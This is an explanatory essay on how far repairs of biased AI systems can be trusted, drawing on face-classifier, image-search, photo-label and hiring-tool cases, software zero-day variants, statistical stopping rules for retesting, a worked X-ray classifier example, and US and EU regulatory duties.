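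In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, a 2022 conference paper, Feng and Shah of the same university then tested whether the improvement held when the query changed slightly. They searched for ten of the original occupations with and without the words "United States", collecting up to 200 images per query from Google and three foreign search engines, Baidu, Naver and Yandex. Google's first results for "CEO United States" showed almost only men, and those for "CEO UK" showed only men. Bing's results followed the same pattern. The share of women also differed between "CEO" and "chief executive officer".

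The size of the problem varied between occupations. Feng and Shah measured how far the share of women in the results was from the real share, with 0 as a perfect match. On Google, with "United States" added to the search, the distance was 0.19 for software developers and 0.17 for CEOs, but only 0.04 for engineers.

They concluded that search engines had fixed individual queries rather than the underlying bias. That is plausible, but they cite no statement from Google about what it changed. Nobody seems to have recorded the results for "CEO United States" in 2015, so the longer query may have improved too, though by less. It may also return different kinds of pages, such as news about the heads of very large companies, who may be men more often than chief executives in general are.

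Measurement error is a smaller concern. Feng and Shah labelled the people in the images with Amazon's face-analysis service, which had a gap of 31 points in 2018. They first compared the service with human labels, and they used human workers for queries where it found faces in fewer than half of the images. Mislabelling could shift a percentage somewhat, but it could hardly make a whole page of results appear to show only men.

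Whatever caused the difference, a retest that used only the original query would have found nothing wrong.

### The label that Google Photos removed

In 2015, about two months after Google Photos launched, software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google responded by preventing the app from giving anything that label. Alciné found the error through ordinary use, without an audit or an explanation method.

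Eight years later, reporters for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) searched a collection of 44 images. Google's app found cats and kangaroos, but the only primates it found were lemurs, although the collection also contained gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys. Apple's photo app did almost the same. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

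Blocking the label is more certain than retraining in one respect, because an app that never uses a label cannot give it to the wrong picture. But because of the block, the reporters could confirm only that the label was missing, and could not test whether the underlying model still confused people with animals. They got a hint from Google Lens, a related product that searches the web with a photograph. Lens did not name the gorilla in a picture but returned photographs of other gorillas, so it could probably recognize the animal.

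Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it before release. Both causes could affect other labels and other apps. Years later, according to a person who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google corrected the error before customers had access. That error may have had a different cause, but an extent-of-cause review in 2015 would have identified the need to check any later product that had to tell people from animals.

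### Amazon's recruiting tool

The case closest to a finding from an explanation method is an experimental Amazon hiring tool, which was not a commercial product. Amazon began building it in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on interviews with five people who knew of the project. By 2015, according to the version of the report in Arab News (2018), the company had realised that the tool did not rate men and women equally for technical jobs.

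Amazon's recruiting tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* describes how Amazon then edited the tool to be neutral to these terms. Amazon's specialists may have found the bias against particular words with a method like LIME, or simply by comparing the scores of different résumés.

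The edit could affect only words that someone had listed. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, noted that the tool also favoured verbs that men tend to use, such as "executed" and "captured". These are harder to neutralise than "women's" because they may also reflect a candidate's experience. Even if Amazon had neutralised both verbs, it would have had no assurance that the tool treated other words fairly.

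Amazon abandoned the tool, but not necessarily because the patch failed. According to the ACLU, Amazon dropped it because the problem persisted despite the programmers' efforts. But Arab News reported that the tool was returning results almost at random, which would be reason enough to drop it even if it had treated women and men alike. No retest has been published that could show which explanation is right.

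### Variants of patched software flaws

Software companies have much more experience with patches. Google's researchers track zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a patch is available, and count how many are variants, meaning that they are closely related to a flaw that was already public. The counts come from Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), a follow-up by Stone (2022), and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

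| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

In 2019, for example, attackers took control of a memory-copying operation in a Windows printing component by sending it a certain type of message. In 2020, attackers did the same with another type of message. Microsoft's next patch changed the form of the addresses in these messages, but the flaw remained and could still be triggered in a different way. A fuller patch in January 2021 checked that every copy stayed within the message's own memory.

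Stone says a patch should be correct, meaning that it stops every exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive, meaning that the developer has applied it everywhere the flaw occurs. Companies often blocked only the path used in the demonstrated attack, which is like removing only the metal token from the X-rays.

Later changes can also undo a patch. Developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally reversed the fix in 2016. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by early 2022. Retraining a repaired model on new data could undo its repair in the same way, which is a reason to keep the old tests and run them on every version.

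The share of variants could have risen without patches getting worse. Google lists several possible reasons, including better detection of variants and greater use of them by attackers. More recent reviews do not settle whether patches got worse. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, but did not report how many were variants.

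The comparison with AI products fails in several ways. One is that Google's figures give the share of exploited flaws that were variants, while a developer wants to know the share of repairs that fail. If companies had patched 2,000 flaws and attackers later used variants of 17 of them, fewer than 1% of the patches would have failed in this way, even though variants made up 41% of the year's zero-days.

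Attackers also search for variants, and a published flaw helps them work out where to look. Bias in a product does harm without an attacker, because the people affected encounter it in ordinary use. An undiscovered gap in a face classifier therefore does harm from the first day, while a variant that no attacker has found may do none for years.

Finally, a security researcher can compare a patch with the faulty code and judge whether it addresses the root cause, but a neural network has no faulty lines to inspect, so a developer has to rely on tests. Retraining may also change behaviour unrelated to the bias, whereas most software patches leave the rest of the program as it was. These changes can be improvements, as when the new face classifiers became more accurate overall as well as fairer.

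### How far the repairs reached

Of these repairs, the updates to the gender classifiers generalized the most, since they worked on new faces. If the companies did this by using more varied training data, the result agrees with the laboratory experiments, in which balancing the data could remove the reward for using a whole family of cues. The narrower repairs, to a label and a few words, show no sign of affecting anything beyond their targets, and the change to the "CEO" results had little if any effect on the longer query. None of the repairs provides evidence of progress on another task.

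Most of these cycles provide little direct evidence about explanation methods, because they began with outcomes. An outcome test identifies the people a product fails, and the developer must then find out why. An explanation identifies a feature, so developers may be tempted to remove only that feature, as Amazon did at first with "women's". But the type of finding does not determine the type of repair. Google chose the narrowest repair available for Google Photos, even though the complaint was about an outcome.

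It is hard to find comparable cases for language models, in which an outsider tests a commercial product before and after the company repairs a stated bias. The hiring study by Gao, Jiang and Yan comes close, but it found a reversal between successive models, not within one product after a known repair. Nobody can say which change in training caused the reversal, or whether any company intended it.

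### Which cycles become public

A failed repair makes a better story than a successful one. Suppose that 20% of repairs fail, and that outsiders publish retests of 60% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. Out of 1,000 repairs, the public would read about 120 failures and 80 successes, and might conclude that 60% of repairs fail. We would expect headlines like those about Google Photos and "CEO" searches in this case, but also if most repairs did fail.

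Companies also report selectively, usually in the other direction. They announce improvements, as IBM did with its figure of 3.46%, and have little reason to publicise a failed repair. The public learned of Amazon's tool only because people familiar with it spoke to a reporter. Successful corrections can also stay hidden. Google fixed the Nest camera before release, and the public learned of the fix from one unnamed source.

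The Gender Shades re-audit is less open to this problem than the other cases, because Raji and Buolamwini retested every company in the first audit and published the successes. All three had narrowed their gaps, though IBM's was still almost 17 points. But three companies under heavy public scrutiny are a poor sample of developers, most of whom repair their products without expecting an outsider to repeat the test.

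An auditor can use these cases to decide what to retest, such as neighbouring queries, other tasks and other products with similar training data. To estimate how likely a given repair is to fail, she would instead need a developer's full record of repairs, including those that never attracted attention, and a retest of each one.

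## How much evidence a repaired model needs

Nobody has a full record of how often repairs fail, so an auditor has to judge a repaired classifier by testing it again. She must decide which earlier results still apply, how many new tests to run and what to do if the classifier fails one.

### Which earlier evidence still counts

A retrained classifier is a new model. The old test scores, including the good ones, and any clean reports on features such as scanner type describe weights that the developer has replaced. The auditor's findings about the data still hold, since the two hospitals still have different scanners and patients. If the new classifier has the same design, the detection rates she measured on planted flaws are also a reasonable guide to how well the method would detect flaws in it.

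Some repairs preserve more of the old evidence. If the developer paints out the tag before passing the X-ray to the unchanged classifier, the predictions for X-rays that never had a tag stay the same, so their old results still count. If the developer retrains only the last layer, old probe results still describe the frozen layers, but any prediction may have changed.

EU product rules follow a similar principle. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites official guidance that manufacturers need not repeat tests of aspects that a modification has not affected. Engineers can often tell from a machine's design which aspects those are, but the developer of a retrained network has to find out by running the old and new versions on the same images.

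A repair can also affect systems that nobody changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward afterwards. If the first system's provider retrains it on newer patients, the same score may no longer mean the same risk, and the alarms may become less reliable. An auditor retesting a repaired classifier should therefore also test any system that uses its output.

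### Tests without a failure

If a model fails on a share *p* of cases, the probability that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%. For large *n*, that gives

95% upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

If a repaired model passes all of 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it is about 0.1%. At 99% confidence, the bound after *n* tests without a failure is about 4.6/*n*, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 such tests.

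The auditor has to define failure so that a good model could have no failures. A pneumonia classifier that is right 96% of the time would soon fail if every wrong diagnosis counted. She could instead count a failure whenever swapping the hospital tag changes the predicted probability of pneumonia by more than five percentage points.

### Stopping rules after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked what should happen when a system fails such a test. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensors detect a dangerous condition. The software had to handle about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. If it failed, engineers had to remove the fault before testing again, because the regulator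 would not accept software with a known fault.

One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignored the failure, even though an early failure suggests poor software. The proposal seemed cautious because it also gave no credit for the emergencies that the software had handled before failing. Another problem is that a developer who can repeat the test indefinitely will eventually pass, even without repairing anything. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each time and a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

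Littlewood and Wright's first rule counts every test before and after the repair, as if the failure rate had not changed. The standard calculation requires 4,603 tests if there are no failures and 6,636 if there is one. Their own version uses Bayes' rule, with all failure rates equally likely at the start, and requires one test fewer in each case. If the software fails on the 1,000th test, the repaired version has to pass 5,635 more. If it fails on the 4,602nd, the repaired version has to pass only 2,033 more, so a system that has just failed could need fewer further tests than it did at the start.

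They preferred a second rule, which sets a target for future performance. After *k* failures in *n* tests, a close approximation is

probability of no failure in the next *m* tests ≈ (*n* / (*n* + *m*))^(*k*+1)

With no failures in 4,602 tests, the software has a 99% chance of passing the next 46. With one failure in those tests, that chance is squared and falls to 98%. The risk of a failure has doubled to 2%, and it takes about twice as many tests in total to bring it back to 1%. The table gives the total number of tests under each rule.

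| Failures so far | First rule: 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Second rule: 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 | Second rule: 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

Under the second rule, a failed test always makes the next one longer. The last column also shows that the original target is easy to misread. Software that passes 4,602 tests without a failure still has an 18% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000.

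Both rules start by assuming that all failure rates are equally likely, which is a convenient way to represent ignorance. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, instead consider a collection of possible starting beliefs and calculate the lowest probability of future operation without failure that any of them would give.

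### Whether a repair deserves credit

Developers can reasonably object that the rules treat repaired software as if nobody had repaired it. If engineers have removed a fault, the software should fail less often than before.

Littlewood and Wright replied that nobody knows how much a repair improves reliability. The few available data suggested that some faults cause failures thousands of times as often as others, so removing a fault may make almost no difference. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Their rules do not account for this, and they admitted that the rules are not conservative enough in that respect.

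An auditor can sometimes measure how many of a classifier's errors a fault caused. If the old classifier made 40 errors on 1,000 X-rays, and swapping the tag corrected 30 of them, she can estimate that a perfect repair would also correct about 30. Littlewood and Wright had no such estimate. With it, she can give the repair some credit if the new classifier corrects most errors of this kind on fresh X-rays and still gets right what the old one got right. She needs to check the latter because a repair can create new errors, as some repairs to the UrbanCars networks did.

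*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work from 2020 on how to assess a system that replaces an older one, or that moves to a new environment after use elsewhere. Work from 2021 extended this to more general arguments that a system has improved. An auditor who wants to give credit for a repair needs such an argument, with evidence that the new classifier is at least as good as the old one.

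### What the numbers assume

These bounds hold only if the tests resemble actual use. The reactor's owner had a simulator that chose a type of emergency, such as a broken pipe, and then details such as the size and location of the break, each with the probability expected in operation. For the classifier, the auditor would draw X-rays at random from those a hospital takes.

Suppose a classifier labels all 3,000 test X-rays correctly, but only 60 of them have a misleading tag. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for the whole test set but about 5% for X-rays with a misleading tag. At a hospital where a fifth of X-rays have such a tag, failures on these alone could bring the overall failure rate to 1%, ten times the bound for the whole test set.

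The tests also have to be independent. If 4,600 X-rays come from 460 patients, and the classifier fails on either all or none of a patient's images, the auditor has only 460 independent tests, so the 99% bound is 1% rather than 0.1%. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derives conservative bounds for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

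The audit that guided the repair can't serve as the retest, because the developer has chosen the repair that does well on it. If ten versions of a repair all have a true failure rate of 5%, each should fail on about ten of the audit's 200 X-rays. But if their errors are independent, the luckiest version will fail on only about five, and a developer who chooses it will report a failure rate of about 2.5%. In practice, the versions would share many errors, which would reduce this effect. If the developer had also trained on the audit's X-rays, the result would be even more misleading.

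The same thing can happen to a fresh test set. Once the developer has seen which of its X-rays the classifier failed on and used them for another repair, the auditor needs a new set.

### A retest for the X-ray classifier

In the running example, a heatmap highlighted the hospital tag. The auditor confirmed that the classifier relied on it and traced the shortcut to the pooled data. The developer then equalised the two hospitals' pneumonia rates and retrained the classifier.

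The auditor writes down what the new version has to achieve before testing it. All the X-rays come from patients who were not in the developer's data or the first audit. The numbers are again invented.

| Part of the retest | What the auditor does | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Removed feature | Swaps the hospital tag on 460 X-rays | No failures |
| Next most likely features | Changes the side marker, brightness, compression and image border on the same X-rays, one at a time | No failures |
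| Other groups | Compares the share of missed cases among 400 women and 400 men with pneumonia | A gap below 5 points, after allowing for the margin of error |
| Second method | Ranks training examples, because a heatmap found the tag | A direct test of every new feature this suggests |
| New site | Compares accuracy on 1,000 X-rays from a third hospital with accuracy on 1,000 from the original two | A drop of less than 5 points, after allowing for the margin of error |

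She chose 460 X-rays because if none of them produces a failure, she can be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. She sets a bound like this for each of five features, and each bound has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. The group comparison takes the most data. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, she needs about 8,000 X-rays to find 800 cases.

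The new classifier passes the tests for the tag, brightness, compression and border. But changing the side marker moves its prediction by more than five points on six X-rays, so it fails the retest. The developer swaps side markers at random in the training images and retrains the classifier again.

The repaired classifier is another new model, so the auditor needs new X-rays to test it. Under Littlewood and Wright's first rule, a 1% limit requires about 1,450 tests in total after six failures, so the classifier has to pass about 1,000 more. Their stricter rule would require nearly 2,800. The auditor chooses 1,000 because the developer can show that the old version relied on the marker in all six failures. She also repeats all five feature tests on the new X-rays.

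This time there are no failures. The second method finds no new features, but this is only modest evidence because its detection rate is well below 100%. Accuracy is 93% on X-rays from the original hospitals and 91% on those from the third, and this drop of 2 points, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, meets the requirement.

The classifier misses 9% of the cases among women and 11% among men. The margin of error on this 2-point gap is 4.2 points, so the true gap could be above 6. If the measured gap stayed at 2 points, the auditor would need about 770 patients with pneumonia in each group, instead of 400, to show that the true gap is below 5. Until she has them, the hospital can use the classifier only with another safeguard, such as a radiologist who reads every X-ray.

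### What regulators require

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a fault in a medical device must investigate the cause, correct it and check that the correction works without making the device less safe. Since February 2026, US quality rules for devices have followed the international standard ISO 13485, which includes these steps. The manufacturer must also report any correction or removal it makes to reduce a risk to health to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

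The FDA has a separate procedure for planned changes to devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how it will test them. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the FDA authorises these changes as part of the original marketing application, so the manufacturer does not need a new application when it makes them. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August after an earlier final version in December 2024. It also covers when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan could cover regular retraining on balanced data, but it is unlikely to cover a repair for a bias that nobody foresaw.

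The EU AI Act has two relevant duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring tools and many medical devices. The first is described on the European Commission's *Article 20* page. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

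The second duty applies to the repair itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This assessment is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. CERRE explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. It is unclear whether many repairs meet this definition. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer retrains a hiring tool on the past year's applications, which may slightly shift its performance between demographic groups. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases. Apple, Microsoft and other companies gave support or input to the series that included CERRE's paper.

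Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products and gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendment took effect. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the duties for such devices, including the duty to correct, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

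Under the amendment, developers may use sensitive personal data, such as race, to find and correct bias if other data would not be enough, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A developer who deletes the data after one good result would have to collect new data to repeat the group comparison, so the retest should come before the deletion.

### Choosing what to do with the model

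After a retest, a hospital or an employer has four main choices.

| Decision | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Confirmed reliance that could cause serious harm, and no safeguard that reduces the harm enough |
| Restrict its use | A passed retest for the permitted cases, and a reliable way to keep other cases out |
| Keep a human reviewer | A measured rate at which reviewers catch the model's errors during ordinary work |
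| Restore unsupervised use | A pass on every part of the retest in the setting where the model will work, and monitoring for later changes |

Withdrawing the classifier requires the least evidence about the repair, but patients may wait longer for a diagnosis if the hospital has too few radiologists. The hospital should compare the harm from those delays with the harm the classifier's errors would likely cause.

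A restriction works only if staff can recognise the excluded cases. A hospital can easily limit the classifier to adults because its records include patients' ages, but it can't reliably exclude images with compression traces that nobody can see.

A lower standard can be acceptable for the model if a human also reviews the cases. The reactor software needed a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000 because the plant had other defences, including a simpler shutdown system without software. But a backup helps less if it fails in the same cases. Suppose the classifier and a radiologist working alone each miss 10 of every 100 pneumonia cases. If their errors are independent, together they miss only one case in 100. If the classifier's all-clear leads the radiologist to overlook half of the cases it missed, together they miss five. The hospital should therefore measure the catch rate with the classifier's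 output on the screen, because that is how the radiologist will work.

The evidence for unsupervised use includes monitoring because the retest covers only one period. If the hospital buys a new scanner or the developer retrains the classifier, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

### Developers who look for flaws

Requirements like these may seem to penalize honest developers. A developer whose model fails once in a formal test has to run about 6,600 tests instead of 4,600, while a competitor who never tests has no failures to explain.

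The competitor should have to pass the first 4,600 tests too. Without tests, we have no useful upper bound on its failure rate, and the lack of a known bias offers little reassurance, as the Gender Shades re-audit showed for Amazon and Kairos.

The longer test also applies only to failures in the formal test. A developer who finds and repairs the hospital-tag flaw beforehand starts that test with no failures counted, which gives developers a reason to search early. The auditor may still expect more undiscovered flaws in a model with a known flaw, but the developer's record of the cause and the repair can lower that estimate. Regulators can also reduce fines for developers who report their own flaws, while still requiring equally strong evidence that the repair worked.

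The objection is stronger against the EU's transition rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A developer who finds a bias and makes a major repair could therefore face a full conformity assessment, while a competitor whose system has the same bias avoids one by leaving it in place. Regulators could remove this incentive by requiring both developers to test for the bias.
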